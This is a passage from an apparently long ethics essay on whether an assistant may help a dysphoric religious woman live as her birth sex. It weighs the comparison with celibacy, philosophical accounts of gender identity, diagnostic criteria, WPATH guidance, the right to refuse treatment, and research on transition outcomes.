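Correspondingly, men are people whom society privileges because it takes them to be male. On this account, what people feel inside doesn't affect whether they are men or women.

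Jenkins tests Haslanger's definition on four situations a trans woman might be in. In the first, she keeps her identity private and others take her for a man. In the second, she presents as a woman but people think she is pretending. In the third, people accept her as a woman because they believe she has typically female bodily features. In the fourth, people accept her as a woman whatever her body is like, as often happens in trans communities. Haslanger's definition counts her as functioning as a woman only in the third situation, and then only if she is also subordinated because of how people see her body. Jenkins rejects this result, but she keeps the definition as an account of gender as a class and adds the map as an account of gender as an identity.

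Haslanger's definition comes closest to the lived-gender mapping, because it makes gender depend on a person's life among other people. But Anna's plan wouldn't necessarily change her gender on this definition. If her colleagues already take her to be female and she is worse off because of it, she is already a woman, and wearing a skirt wouldn't change that. If she had been living as a man and her colleagues had believed her body was male, going back would probably change her gender. The definition is most useful here as a reminder that other people help to decide what Anna's clothes mean.

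The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's theory supports the lived-gender mapping more directly. As Cosker-Rowland summarises it, to have a gender identity is to be disposed to act in ways associated with that gender in one's context. A person can keep a disposition for some time without acting on it, as a smoker does in the first month after quitting. But if Anna practised feminine conduct until it came naturally, her dispositions would have changed, and on McKitrick's view so would her identity.

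### Which mapping holds up best

The strongest evidence against the lived-gender mapping comes from trans people who have hidden their gender identity. Watt quotes the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, a trans woman who concealed hers from nearly everyone for 33 years. If having a gender identity required expressing it, people like Chappell would have had no identity to hide during those years. Most people who support transition would reject that conclusion, so they can't easily argue that Anna's identity must change as soon as she stops expressing it.

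This argument defeats only the strict version of the mapping. Chappell wasn't trying to become someone who felt like a man, so her case doesn't show what many years of deliberate practice would do to someone who was trying to change how they felt. Jenkins's map account and McKitrick's dispositional account both allow for gradual change. The distinction between expression and identity therefore seems to carry over to Anna at any given time, but is less certain to do so over decades. On the dysphoria mapping, she may also suffer greatly even if her identity doesn't change.

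There may also be no single answer for everyone. Briggs, in *What Even Is Gender?*, written with B. R. George, recommends paying attention to individual variation over looking for one universal language of gender. According to Hernandez and Bell, Briggs and George also worry that people searching for a deep identity can get stuck and fail to act on feelings they already have. An assistant could learn most of what it needs, without settling which philosopher is right, by asking Anna how she feels about her body, what she likes to be called and what she finds hard to wear.

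### Four differences from celibacy

A man can be celibate without doing anything, but to live as a woman, Anna has to buy clothes, answer to a name and introduce herself to strangers. Her plan therefore looks less like restraint and more like a performance that somebody has to coach.

The best reply is that both ways of life involve doing some things and refraining from others. Celibate people have to build friendships, plan for holidays and find things to do with their evenings. Much of Anna's plan may consist of not doing things, such as not taking testosterone and not changing her documents. Even Watt, who wants dress, body shape and voice to indicate a person's sex, says the cue may be subtle. She thinks rigid expectations can harm people who are atypical for their sex and make it harder for them to accept their sex.

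The reply works well if Anna's rule is modest. If the rule requires her to be conspicuously feminine, she is less like a celibate gay man than like one who marries a woman for religious reasons. He has also committed himself to acting out a role every day, and someone comfortable supporting celibacy may reasonably be more hesitant to support his marriage. The marriage still wouldn't be an attempt to change his orientation unless he or his helper hoped it would make him straight.

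Sex takes up a small part of most people's week, whereas gender comes up whenever someone uses a gendered pronoun, walks into a public toilet or fills in a form. A celibate man may go a whole working day without being reminded of his decision, but Anna probably can't.

Defenders can answer that celibacy affects much more than sex. It can affect whether someone has a partner, whether he has children and who looks after him when he is old. They can also say that dysphoria doesn't always take up all of a person's attention. Watt borrows Yarhouse's comparison of dysphoria to a computer icon that can fill the screen or shrink into a corner. Someone whose dysphoria is usually in the background might find it tolerable to be called "she" forty times a day.

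The answer shows that the two burdens overlap, but not that they are equal. A person has fewer chances to rest from a burden that is present all day. This is a reason for a helper to take Anna's distress more seriously and to expect that she may need to revise the plan, but not a reason to count help with clothes as an attempt to change Anna's identity.

A celibate man in a Side B church can say that he is gay, so his friends know something true and important about him, and he doesn't have to pretend to be attracted to women. Anna's situation is quite similar if she can say that she is transgender and live as a woman, but if she has to deny being transgender, she is being asked to give up more than he is.

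Hiding a gender identity is itself a strain. Chappell wrote that the secrecy gave her "more or less permanent imposter syndrome" and that concealment was "exhausting and profoundly dispiriting". This is one person's account, but it describes a burden that a celibate man who is open about being gay mostly escapes.

A conservative believer might reply that Anna can be truthful without using the word "transgender". Watt reports that Yarhouse distinguishes between "I am someone who experiences dysphoria", "I am a transgender person" and "I am transgender", which express increasing degrees of identification. One of the 13 Side B interviewees made a similar distinction between "trans" and "trans man". Anna might prefer to say that she experiences dysphoria because she sees it as something that happens to her, not as who she is.

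The reply succeeds if Anna chooses her own words and has people she can speak to freely, but not if a pastor lets her mention dysphoria only as something she used to have. Of the four differences, this one is probably the most important for judging whether a form of the plan is acceptable, because Anna's freedom to tell the truth is good evidence that nobody is trying to take the feeling away.

**What people infer from dress.** Strangers can't tell that a man is celibate, but they draw conclusions from how people dress. Watt bases her case on this, in response to a defence of transition that compares it to adoption. An adoptive mother really is a mother, though she isn't her child's biological mother and need not pretend to be. On this defence, a trans woman can likewise truthfully live as a woman without claiming to be biologically female.

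Watt instead imagines an infertile woman who is about to adopt a baby and wants everyone to treat her as the biological mother. The woman wears maternity clothes, talks about her due date, perhaps takes medication to look pregnant, and checks into a maternity ward when the baby is born. Watt doesn't think this is always wrong. In a society that punished unauthorised pregnancies, for instance, the pretence might protect the biological mother. But she thinks there is a moral onus against it, meaning the woman would need a serious reason. The appearance of pregnancy is a reliable sign of something that matters to other people, and the woman would make it less reliable.

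She argues that looking like a man or a woman is a sign in the same way. People use it to recognise possible husbands and wives, to find role models for themselves or their children, and to judge what they can discuss in front of somebody. She thinks the onus against taking hormones is heavier than the onus against cross-dressing, because the body, unlike clothes, is the person's very self. She also sees an onus against using pronouns that don't match a person's sex, although she denies that using them is exactly lying. She accepts that cross-dressing, and even hormones, may sometimes be permissible to relieve anxiety, depression or suicidal feelings, and that someone who wants to detransition may have good reasons to wait.

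One objection is that Anna might feel deceptive in a skirt, because it hides how she feels. Watt replies that sex concerns public roles, while painful feelings are private. A new mother shouldn't normally conceal that she has a baby, but she need not tell everyone that she has post-natal depression. The comparison partly answers the objection, because Anna doesn't owe strangers an account of her dysphoria. It's less convincing for close friends, who Watt admits may feel they should have been told sooner.

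Bettcher's work suggests a deeper objection. She agrees with Watt that clothes carry a message in mainstream society, which she describes as a signal about a person's genitals. But she regards this practice as abusive, because people enforce it with condemnation and sometimes violence. In the trans communities she describes, a dress or the words "I am a woman" carry no such message. If the meaning of clothes depends on a convention, people can change the convention instead of complying with it. Watt would answer that even a woman who told everyone her pregnancy was simulated would be using words and appearances that didn't belong to her. But that assumes that certain appearances belong to one sex, which Bettcher denies. Watt's point about recognising possible spouses will also mainly persuade people who share her traditional view of marriage.

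Even so, Watt's argument gives Anna a reason to dress as a woman that is unrelated to changing how she feels. She might want to be honest, as she understands honesty, with the people she meets. She could achieve this aim completely while still feeling male, so in this respect the difference from celibacy helps her case. Watt's own ideal goes further, because she thinks people should try to conform their perceptions to their sexed body, as far as they attend to it at all. A helper who took up only Watt's argument about signs would be supporting conduct, but one who worked towards the whole ideal would be trying to change how Anna perceives herself.

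### Ten requests

"Help me live as a woman" could cover many smaller requests. The table sorts ten of them on the assumption that felt identity can persist when expression changes, and that Anna has chosen the aim herself. In the request about stopping hormones, she had already started taking testosterone. The categories are moral, and a law might sort the requests differently.

| Request | Category | Reason |
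|---|---|---|
| Choosing women's clothes | Support for conduct | She can wear the clothes and go on feeling male. |
| Using her birth name | Support for conduct | She can answer to a name without agreeing that it describes her inner sense of herself. |
| Asking others to call her "she" | Support for conduct | She already uses the word for herself, and the request concerns how other people speak. |
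| Declining hormones | Support for conduct | Refusing a treatment is the part of her plan most like abstaining from sex. |
| Coping with distress | Support for conduct | The help makes a hard day bearable and doesn't require her to feel female. |
| Ceasing to feel male | Attempted change of identity | The feeling itself is the target. |
| Stopping hormones | Support for conduct | She is ending a treatment, which she should do with the clinician who prescribed it. Her identity may stay the same. |
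| Praying about her gender | Unclear | She might pray for strength to keep to her plan or for a different gender identity. |
| Making her voice more feminine | Unclear | She might want strangers to recognise her as a woman, or hope that practice will make her feel like one. |
| Hiding dysphoria from her church | Unclear | She might want ordinary privacy, or might be hiding out of fear or under orders. |

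Prayer is an unclear case because it can be a way to cope or an attempt to change one's identity. If Anna wants a short prayer for mornings when getting dressed is difficult, an assistant can write one that asks for patience and courage. If she wants a prayer that God will make her feel like a woman, and a programme for repeating it until he does, she is asking for help with changing her identity. A single prayer that mentions such a hope is a harder case. Many believers pray for things they don't expect to receive, and writing down Anna's hope differs from telling her that it will come true.

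Voice practice is harder to classify than clothes because its repetition is meant to make a new way of speaking automatic, whereas Anna can take off a skirt when she gets home. Haslanger describes racial identity as partly bodily and habitual, and if gender identity is similar, a practised way of speaking could become part of it. Someone who had taken testosterone and wanted strangers on the telephone to stop calling her "sir" would be asking for help with conduct, but someone who recorded herself each night to check whether she felt more female would be asking for something else.

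Hiding dysphoria from a church can be reasonable. Most people don't tell a whole congregation about their mental health, and Anna may have good reason to think some members would gossip. An assistant could help her decide whom to tell and how to deflect a nosy question. The request looks different if she has nobody to confide in, or if a leader has told her never to mention it. She would then be suppressing something she might otherwise say about herself, and would lose the openness that makes the comparison with a celibate gay man plausible.

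The clearer rows can shift too. Helping Anna with clothes becomes an attempt to change her identity if she plans to wear them as an exercise in feeling female, as some change programmes once taught gay men masculine habits to make them straight. So does helping her cope with distress if the method is to persuade her that she was never really male. In either case, it is useful to ask what Anna would count as success. If she wants to get through a Sunday service without a panic attack, she is asking for help with living, but if she wants to stop feeling like a man, she is asking for something the celibacy defence doesn't cover.

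Someone who accepts the lived-gender mapping would sort the list differently. Clothes, name, pronouns and voice would all count as attempts to change identity. The question about success would not alter that, because on this view the change happens through the conduct itself. Declining hormones would be harder to classify, since a person can live as a man without them. Help with coping would be the least affected, because it can ease Anna's distress without requiring her to live in any particular way.

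## The objection that transition is treatment for distress

Someone could agree that Anna's gender identity may survive a change of clothes and still think it wrong to help her. Her diagnosis gives them an argument that doesn't apply to the gay man who wants to be celibate:

1. Gender dysphoria is a recognised source of suffering.
2. Transition is an established treatment for it.
3. Sex with a partner doesn't treat any condition.
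4. So whoever helps Anna forgo transition helps her go without treatment, and whoever helps a gay man stay celibate does not.

Even if all of this is true, helping Anna could still be acceptable, because the argument shows only that the two kinds of help differ. To conclude that helping her is wrong, the objector must also believe that it is wrong to help an adult go without treatment, and few people believe that about every adult and every treatment.

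### Whether the diagnosis implies suffering

American clinicians diagnose gender dysphoria with the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR. Its publisher is the American Psychiatric Association, a different body from the American Psychological Association, whose task force wrote about celibacy. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *What Is Gender Dysphoria*, being transgender is not a diagnosis, and only some transgender people have dysphoria. An adult may have it if the gender she experiences or expresses has differed markedly from her birth sex for at least six months, and if at least two of these are true of her:

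- Her gender is markedly at odds with her sex characteristics, such as her breasts.
- She strongly wants to be rid of those characteristics because of the mismatch.
- She strongly wants the sex characteristics of the other gender.
- She strongly wants to be another gender.
- She strongly wants people to treat her as another gender.
- She is convinced that she has another gender's typical feelings and reactions.

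She must also have clinically significant distress, or impairment in her social life, her work or some other important area.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a different diagnosis, gender incongruence, in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). The psychologist Peggy Cohen-Kettenis writes in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (2020) that the name makes the mismatch itself the core of the condition. The comparison below draws partly on *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses* (2022), by the psychiatrist Crocq.

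| | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in adults | Gender dysphoria | Gender incongruence |
| Distress or impairment | Necessary for the diagnosis | Common, but not necessary |
| Minimum duration | Six months | Several months |
| Where it belongs | Mental disorders | Conditions related to sexual health |

The WHO had two reasons for the change. Its working group had noticed that some people who sought reassignment, especially young adolescents in accepting surroundings, "may be neither distressed nor impaired" (quoted in *Gender Incongruence of Childhood*, 2017). The WHO had also concluded that the condition was not really a mental health condition, according to its official Lale Say (UN News, 2019).

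An objector who relies on ICD-11 therefore can't infer from the diagnosis alone that a person is suffering. Anna's diagnosis is gender dysphoria, though, so her clinician must have found distress or impairment to make it. She is probably suffering, as the objection assumes, but the diagnosis doesn't establish how bad her distress is now or what causes it. As Crocq notes, ICD-11 describes distress as particularly common where other people disapprove. Anna might be miserable because she has breasts, or because someone at church keeps remarking on her walk. Testosterone could change her body, but it wouldn't stop the remarks and might well make them worse.

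A condition can still need medical care after it is removed from the list of mental disorders, just as pregnant women need doctors even though pregnancy isn't an illness. Crocq writes that the new diagnoses were meant to make hormones and surgery easier to obtain. The objector therefore has less reason under ICD-11 to assume distress, but can still call transition health care.

### Whether transition is the treatment for everyone

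The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), an international association with more than 3,000 members, publishes the field's best-known guidelines, the Standards of Care. Version 8 (2022) describes hormones and surgery as safe and effective at reducing dysphoria, and as medically necessary for those who need them. WPATH also campaigns for access to this care, so its endorsement doesn't replace the outcome studies. But hormones and surgery are established treatments in the ordinary sense that the specialists who treat the condition recommend them.

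WPATH doesn't recommend medical treatment to everyone with dysphoria. It writes that people may need "all, some, or none" of the available interventions, and tells clinicians to fit treatment to the client's own goals for identity and expression. It says clinicians should recommend medical treatment only if the person has asked for it and the incongruence is marked and sustained. They may offer it to someone who isn't in severe distress, because WPATH thinks treatment can also prevent distress. WPATH doesn't require adults to have psychotherapy first, though it thinks therapy can help some of them cope with dysphoria or explore their identity.

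Psychiatrists have long known that some people who identify with the other gender want no medical steps. From 1987 until 1994, the American manual had a separate diagnosis for those who did not pursue reassignment. *Gender-affirming health care needs, barriers to care, and health and wellbeing* (2025) reports a nationwide survey of transgender people in Norway that covered counselling, hormones, chest surgery and two kinds of genital surgery. In every gender identity group, a considerable proportion didn't want particular treatments or didn't know whether they did. But most trans men and trans women said they needed hormones, and most trans men said they needed chest surgery. If Anna feels that she is a man, the people in the survey most like her are the trans men, and most of them wanted treatment.

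A clinician who prescribed nothing for Anna because she wanted no treatment would be following WPATH's advice. But while some people have no use for hormones, others would take them if their faith allowed it, and Anna may be one of these. An assistant could ask her: "If you believed God had no objection, would you want testosterone or surgery?" If she says no, the objection has little to do with the medical part of her plan. If she says yes, she is giving up something that she and many specialists expect would help her, and the objector is right about her situation.

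WPATH's support for individual goals also has a limit that matters for Anna. It recommends against therapy that tries to change a person's gender identity "and lived gender expression" to fit birth sex. In its explanation, it defines change efforts more broadly, as attempts by professionals or others to change identity *or* expression in that direction. Under the broader definition, coaching Anna to dress as a woman might count as a change effort even if nobody wanted her to feel like a woman. WPATH recognizes that some clients ask for such help but still opposes offering it, because nobody has shown that it works and it may do harm.

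WPATH probably means therapists who try to make a client cisgender, that is, to make her gender identity match her birth sex. A client who wants help keeping to her own choice of clothes is asking for something rather different. But the text makes no exception for her, so defenders of Anna's request can cite WPATH more confidently on forgoing medical treatment than on changing how she dresses.

### Social transition and the comparison with celibacy

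The objection fits medical transition much better than social transition. Hormones require a prescription and operations require a surgeon, so someone who declines them is clearly declining treatment. WPATH's list of medically necessary interventions includes both, along with counselling, hair removal and voice therapy. It doesn't include a men's haircut or a new first name, neither of which requires a doctor.

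Social transition can still relieve dysphoria. WPATH calls it extremely beneficial to many people, and the American Psychiatric Association lists new names, pronouns and ways of dressing among the forms of support for people with dysphoria. Under the DSM-5-TR, Anna could qualify for the diagnosis without wanting a different body, because she longs to be a man and to have others treat her as one. In that case, being called "he" at work might help her more than testosterone.

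So the objector might say that anything that reliably eases dysphoria counts as treatment, as exercise does for some people with depression. On that definition, Anna would be going without treatment whenever she wore a skirt. But the definition also undermines the claim that sex with a partner treats nothing. Suppose a celibate gay man becomes clinically depressed because he is lonely. A loving relationship might relieve his depression better than medication, although no doctor would prescribe one. On the objector's definition, he would also be going without treatment if he turned down a relationship.

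The objector therefore has to choose between a narrow and a broad definition of treatment. If treatment means only what clinicians provide, Anna's case differs sharply from celibacy, but the objection has little bearing on clothes and names. If the definition is broad enough to include clothes and names, some celibate people are in the same position as Anna.

One reply is that dysphoria is directly about gender, so living in another gender addresses the complaint itself, whereas a relationship treats depression only by removing one of its causes. A lonely man might instead recover through friends, or a brother who moves nearby. This difference between the cases is one of degree, and it depends on how much each person suffers. A celibate man who can barely get out of bed has a stronger claim on a helper's concern than a woman whose dysphoria bothers her twice a month.

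Psychiatrists have also changed their minds about which kinds of distress count as a condition. In 1980 the American manual included ego-dystonic homosexuality, a diagnosis for people distressed by their own same-sex attraction, in the same group of disorders as transsexualism. The manual no longer includes it. Removing the diagnosis didn't end a religious gay man's distress, which is another reason not to decide how much someone's suffering matters by whether they have a diagnosis.

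### Refusing treatment on religious grounds

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids them to accept blood, and many refuse transfusions even when they might die without one. Doctors may think the belief mistaken, but they generally accept that a competent adult can act on it. In 1990 Ontario's highest court upheld damages against a doctor who had transfused an unconscious Witness carrying a card on which she refused blood, although he may well have saved her life.

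If an adult may refuse a blood transfusion at the risk of death, it is hard to see why Anna should not be allowed to refuse testosterone. Her diagnosis doesn't make her incompetent. WPATH's test for consenting to treatment is whether the person can understand the likely benefits and risks, remember them long enough to decide, and use them in deciding. WPATH adds that many people with significant mental health symptoms can do this. The same test works for refusing treatment.

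The refusal argument would make helping Anna permissible, but for a different reason than helping a gay man stay celibate, which doesn't keep him from any cure. On the refusal argument, Anna has a problem and perhaps a good treatment for it, which she is entitled to decline because she has authority over her own body and life. A helper who relies on this argument therefore can't tell Anna that she is missing nothing by declining.

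An objector who granted Anna the right to refuse but denied that anyone should assist her would be treating her differently from how hospitals treat Witnesses. Before an operation, doctors may treat a Witness's anaemia and plan the surgery to reduce blood loss, which helps her live with her refusal as safely as possible. Practical advice on getting through a wedding in a dress, or treatment for Anna's depression, would have the same purpose.

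The right to refuse one treatment doesn't include a right to receive another. A Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion can't require her surgeon to use a substitute that doesn't work. Likewise, Anna may decline hormones, but that doesn't entitle her to a programme meant to make her feel female. The American Psychological Association's task force reasoned similarly about therapy to change orientation.

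The comparison with blood is less helpful for the daily part of Anna's plan. A patient usually decides about a transfusion once, but Anna will decide what to wear every morning, and a dress might itself bring on her dysphoria. A diabetic Muslim who fasts during Ramadan is a closer parallel, because his fast could aggravate his condition. A good doctor can respect his decision while being honest about the risks, and can help him adjust his medication and agree on a blood-sugar reading at which he will break the fast.

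### Believers who see transition as treatment

Some religious conservatives accept transition because they regard it as medicine, though Anna may think that her faith leaves her no choice. Patrick Parkinson, an Australian legal scholar, argues that a medical view of dysphoria is compatible with the belief that God created two sexes. Christians who hold that belief already accept that some people are born with intersex conditions and don't fit neatly into either sex. He thinks they can likewise accept that a small number of people have severe dysphoria, and that hormones and surgery may be justified for some of them.

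On this view, transition relieves suffering but does not prove that the patient has changed sex. Parkinson notes that some transsexual people believe their biological sex stays the same. He concludes that if someone with severe, intractable dysphoria has medically transitioned, believers could treat them as functionally living in the new gender for most purposes. They could make exceptions, such as for ordination to the Catholic priesthood.

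Parkinson contrasts this with a newer view that each person discovers their own gender, which needs no diagnosis and may be neither male nor female. He thinks this view conflicts with traditional Christian belief. He also finds it awkward that some of its supporters deny that gender identity is a medical matter but want insurers or public health services to pay for hormones and surgery. This is awkward, but the pregnancy example shows that the two positions don't contradict each other.

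Parkinson's argument doesn't show that Anna ought to transition. He was writing about when the law should exempt religious organisations from rules against discrimination, so he was mostly concerned with how believers should treat people who have already transitioned. His argument would also be odd as personal advice, because he thinks believers can more easily recognise a person who has had surgery than one who has only declared a new identity, whereas Yarhouse prefers the least invasive step that works.

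Other conservatives reject the medical argument. The Anglican Diocese of Sydney, whose report Parkinson discusses, also starts from the belief that God created two sexes, while accepting that intersex conditions exist. But it holds that relieving mental suffering by harming a healthy body can't be ethical. It would therefore regard a mastectomy for dysphoria as an injury even if the patient felt better afterwards.

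The relevant view depends on Anna's reason for refusing treatment. If she refuses only because she believes there are two sexes, she may not know that someone can hold that belief and still accept treatment. If she thinks her body is a gift that she mustn't alter, Parkinson's argument gives her little reason to reconsider.

### How much of the objection survives

Adults may decline even treatments that would probably help them, so the objection isn't a good reason to turn Anna away. But it does show that the celibacy comparison can't justify her whole request. If her dysphoria is severe and she would want hormones if her faith allowed them, a helper has to rely on her right to refuse treatment, and the weight of that right depends on how sound her decision is. The objection is much weaker if she has never wanted medical treatment, or if she mainly wants help choosing a jacket.

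The assistant therefore has to do more under the treatment-refusal model than under the celibacy model. Anna's choice has to be informed, so she should know that WPATH recommends medical transition for some people with dysphoria, that many people take only some of the steps, and that Christians who share much of her theology disagree about transition. She has a diagnosis and may have heard all of this from her clinician, so the assistant can ask what she already knows and tell her the rest. It doesn't need to repeat the information whenever she asks about shoes.

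It should also find out exactly what she is refusing. Many Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse whole blood accept some products made from it, and a doctor who didn't ask would withhold more than the patient's belief required. Anna might reject testosterone, but if her periods are the worst days of her month, she might be glad to learn that a doctor can often stop them with ordinary contraceptives.

A refusal should be the patient's own. Careful doctors ask a Jehovah's Witness about blood transfusions when relatives and church elders are out of the room, because she may be afraid of what they will think. An assistant can't see who is sitting beside Anna, but it can ask whether she would make the same choice if nobody at church found out. Her answer may also change with time. An assistant that counted her days in women's clothes and congratulated her on the streak would make it harder for her to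 say she had changed her mind. It would be better to tell her at the start that she can change or drop the plan and still get the assistant's help.

The worse Anna's dysphoria is, the more closely the assistant needs to watch for trouble. The American Psychiatric Association reports that suicide rates are markedly higher among transgender people than in the general population, and even some Side B Christians who favour living as one's birth sex make an exception for severe distress. The assistant can't measure Anna's dysphoria precisely, but it can help her decide in advance what would make her stop and call her clinician. She might choose a week without proper sleep, or the first morning she can't face leaving the house. Thoughts of suicide should be on the list whether or not she suggests them, and if she has them, the assistant should help her get urgent support before it says anything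 more about how she dresses.

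## Evidence on transition, on living as one's birth sex and on attempts to change gender identity

The treatment objection assumes that transition would relieve Anna's distress, and her plan assumes that she can live tolerably without it. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more than the second. Most of their evidence comes from surveys and clinic records, in which people who transition may differ from people who don't in many ways besides their treatment. The main exception is a small randomised trial of testosterone in people who wanted to make their bodies more masculine, as Anna might if her faith allowed it.

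### Whether transition relieves distress in adults

*Early Access to Testosterone Therapy in Transgender and Gender-Diverse Adults Seeking Masculinization* (Nolan, Zwickl and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 64 adults from clinics in Melbourne. Half were to start testosterone within a week, and the other half stayed on the usual three-month waiting list. Everyone answered questionnaires about dysphoria, depression and suicidal thoughts at the start and after three months. The results cover 31 people in each group, because the researchers excluded one person who put off starting testosterone and one on the waiting list who began an antidepressant and a hormone to stop periods.

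| Measure (higher is worse) | Testosterone group, start and 3 months | Waiting group, start and 3 months | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysphoria, 14 to 70 | 46.2, then 38.0 | 44.0, then 43.4 | 7.2 points |
| Depression, 0 to 27 | 15.2, then 8.6 | 14.1, then 13.4 | 5.6 points |
| Suicidal thoughts, 0 to 50 | 12.0, then 5.6 | 11.6, then 11.8 | 6.5 points |

The average depression score in the testosterone group fell by a large amount, from the "moderate to severe" range to "mild". A change of five points on this scale counts as clinically significant. Dysphoria fell on average by less than the 11 points that count as a real change on that questionnaire, but 12 of the 31 people on testosterone improved by at least that much, and nobody on the waiting list did. Of the people who had thoughts of death or self-harm at the start, 11 in the testosterone group and one in the waiting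 group no longer had them.

Because participants were randomly assigned to start testosterone immediately or wait, differences in health or family support probably don't explain why the testosterone group did better. But participants knew which group they were in. Those who got a prescription may have felt better before the drug had much effect on their bodies, and those who had to wait may have felt discouraged. Nolan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of knowing about it. They also think three months is too short for much physical masculinisation, which may be why dysphoria fell less than depression did. Hope may therefore account for some of the early relief, but the trial can't show how much, or whether the relief lasted.

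The participants were also mostly younger than Anna, with a median age of 22.5, and about half were non-binary. All of them wanted testosterone. Someone who took it while believing it was a sin might well feel worse.

Longer studies of hormones rarely assign patients to treatment at random. WPATH commissioned a review of 20 studies for its standards of care, which Kellan Baker and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published in 2021. They found that hormone treatment was associated with better quality of life and less depression and anxiety. They had limited confidence in this finding because the samples were small, the study designs could introduce bias and many patients were having other treatments at the same time. They couldn't draw any conclusion about deaths by suicide.

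Clinics often don't record the outcomes that would settle the matter. *Patient-reported outcomes, provider-reported outcomes, and physiologic parameters after gender-affirming hormone treatment*, a review of Canadian research up to December 2023, found 34 studies with 3,990 patients. Only half reported how patients said they were doing, and about a third used a standardised questionnaire to ask them.

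Individual studies also differ in their results. *Gender-affirming hormone therapy, quality of life, and the role of oestradiol* compared people who were taking hormones with people who weren't. Among participants who were male at birth, those on hormones averaged 51.4 for psychological health and the others 36.9, but the two groups didn't clearly differ in physical health, social relationships or living conditions. *Effect of gender-affirming treatments on depression and anxiety symptoms in transgender people*, which followed a group of patients through past records, found no significant link between gender-related wellbeing and either hormones or surgery. That result is compatible with a real benefit, since the estimated change for people who had surgery during the study ranged from about one point worse than other people's to about nine points better.

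Surgery is particularly hard to study because the people who have it often differ from those who don't. In 2019 Richard Bränström and John Pachankis reported on 2,679 people in Sweden with a diagnosis of gender incongruence. The more years had passed since someone's surgery, the less likely they were to be in treatment for a mood or anxiety disorder. Critics pointed out that this finding compared surgical patients only with one another. When the researchers compared surgical patients with similar people who had not had surgery, they found no advantage, and the journal published a correction. The people who chose surgery may have been more distressed to begin with, so the second comparison doesn't show that surgery failed.

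Based on the evidence, an adult who wants testosterone is likely to get some relief in the first months of taking it, especially from depression. Much less is known about how large the benefit is after five or ten years.

### Regret and detransition

Some people regret transition, and some detransition (stop or reverse it). In 2021 Valeria Bustos and colleagues pooled 27 studies of nearly 8,000 surgical patients and estimated that about 1% regretted surgery. Critics replied that the studies defined regret in different ways and lost touch with many patients. Patients who regret surgery may not want to return to the clinic. The true figure is probably higher than 1%, but it would have to be many times higher for regret to be common.

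More people stop taking hormones. Christina Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined the records of 952 people in the US military's health system, which also covers service members' families. Four years after starting, about 70% were still getting hormones through the system, including about 64% of those who were female at birth. The records don't show why the others stopped getting them there. They might have changed their minds, moved to another supplier, or been satisfied with changes they already had, such as a deeper voice. If someone in Anna's position took testosterone for a few years and then stopped, any deepening of her voice would generally remain.

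In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, about 13% of respondents who had ever taken steps to transition said they had gone back to living as their birth sex, at least for a while. Most of them gave at least one outside reason, such as pressure from family. But the survey was for people who identified as transgender when they answered it, so it missed those who had detransitioned and no longer identified that way. They might have given different reasons.

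### What the dispute about minors means for adults

Much of the public argument about transition concerns people under 18. The paediatrician Hilary Cass led a review for England's National Health Service, completed in 2024. The US health department published its own review in 2025, and researchers at McMaster University in Canada published several systematic reviews the same year. All three found the evidence for medical treatment of young people weak.

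*Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, written to advise on care in South Africa, summarises the hormone review carried out for the Cass Review. That review covered 53 studies of people who started hormones before 18. In several studies, patients became more satisfied with their bodies and functioned better, while other studies found no measurable change. Many studies were small, had no comparison group or drew on the same patients as another study.

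The South African review also criticises the Cass-linked work and the McMaster review of hormones. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group sceptical of medical transition for minors, commissioned the McMaster review. The critics think a politicised setting influenced the methods of both reviews and led them to rate studies too low. Yet they accept that the results resembled those of other reviews, which found that mental health stayed stable or improved. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much confidence to place in the studies and what doctors should do in the meantime, more than about what the studies found.

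A low certainty rating means that better research could easily change the estimate, not that the treatment failed. Several McMaster researchers, including Gordon Guyatt, a founder of evidence-based medicine, made this point in August 2025 when they objected to people using their reviews to justify bans.

Anna is 29, so the hardest questions about minors, how their identity will develop after puberty and whether they can consent, don't arise for her. But the McMaster review included people up to 25, and the weaknesses it found are also common in research on older adults.

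The US review of youth treatment favoured psychotherapy over medical treatment. But when a University of York team looked for studies of psychosocial help for dysphoric young people as part of the Cass Review, it found only ten and rated nine low quality. Doubts about hormones are therefore a poor reason to tell anyone, of any age, that counselling will relieve dysphoria instead.

### Adults who do not transition

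People in the waiting group of the Melbourne trial went three months without treatment, and on average they hardly changed. Their dysphoria score fell by 0.6 points and their depression score by 0.7, while their score for suicidal thoughts rose by 0.2. But they expected to get the treatment they wanted soon, whereas Anna would be trying to build a life in which she never takes testosterone. She might feel calmer than they did because she has made a decision, or worse because she has no date to look forward to.

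*Access to gender-affirming hormones during adolescence and mental health outcomes* reports a much larger comparison, again from the 2015 US survey. Of the 27,715 respondents, 21,598 had ever wanted hormones. Of these, 8,860 had never had them and 12,257 had started as adults. After adjustment for other differences, those who had started as adults had 0.8 times the odds of having thought about suicide in the past year, compared with those who had never had hormones.

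An odds ratio can make a difference seem larger than it is, because the odds are the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it. If 50 in every 100 people who never had hormones had thought about suicide, an odds ratio of 0.8 would mean about 44 in every 100 among those who started as adults. That is a worthwhile difference if hormones caused it. But people who are poor, isolated or very unwell may find it harder to reach a clinic, and may be more likely to think about suicide for the same reasons.

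The 8,860 would also include people who couldn't pay, people who hadn't yet found a doctor and people who had decided against treatment. Anna is most like the last group, and an average for all 8,860 may describe that group badly. If she has never wanted hormones, the comparison leaves her out, along with the 6,117 respondents who didn't report wanting them.

Research on social transition has a similar gap. *Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA* looked at 22,286 people from the survey who lived at least part of the time in a gender other than their birth sex. On a distress scale from 0 to 24, those whose documents all carried their preferred name and gender averaged 7.0, and those with no such documents averaged 12.2. An association remained after adjusting for poverty, family support and medical transition, among other things. Some of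 it could be because people may find it easier to change their papers once their lives are more settled. The result suggests that recognition helps people who seek it. The sample doesn't include people like Anna, because everyone in it was already living in another gender at least part of the time.

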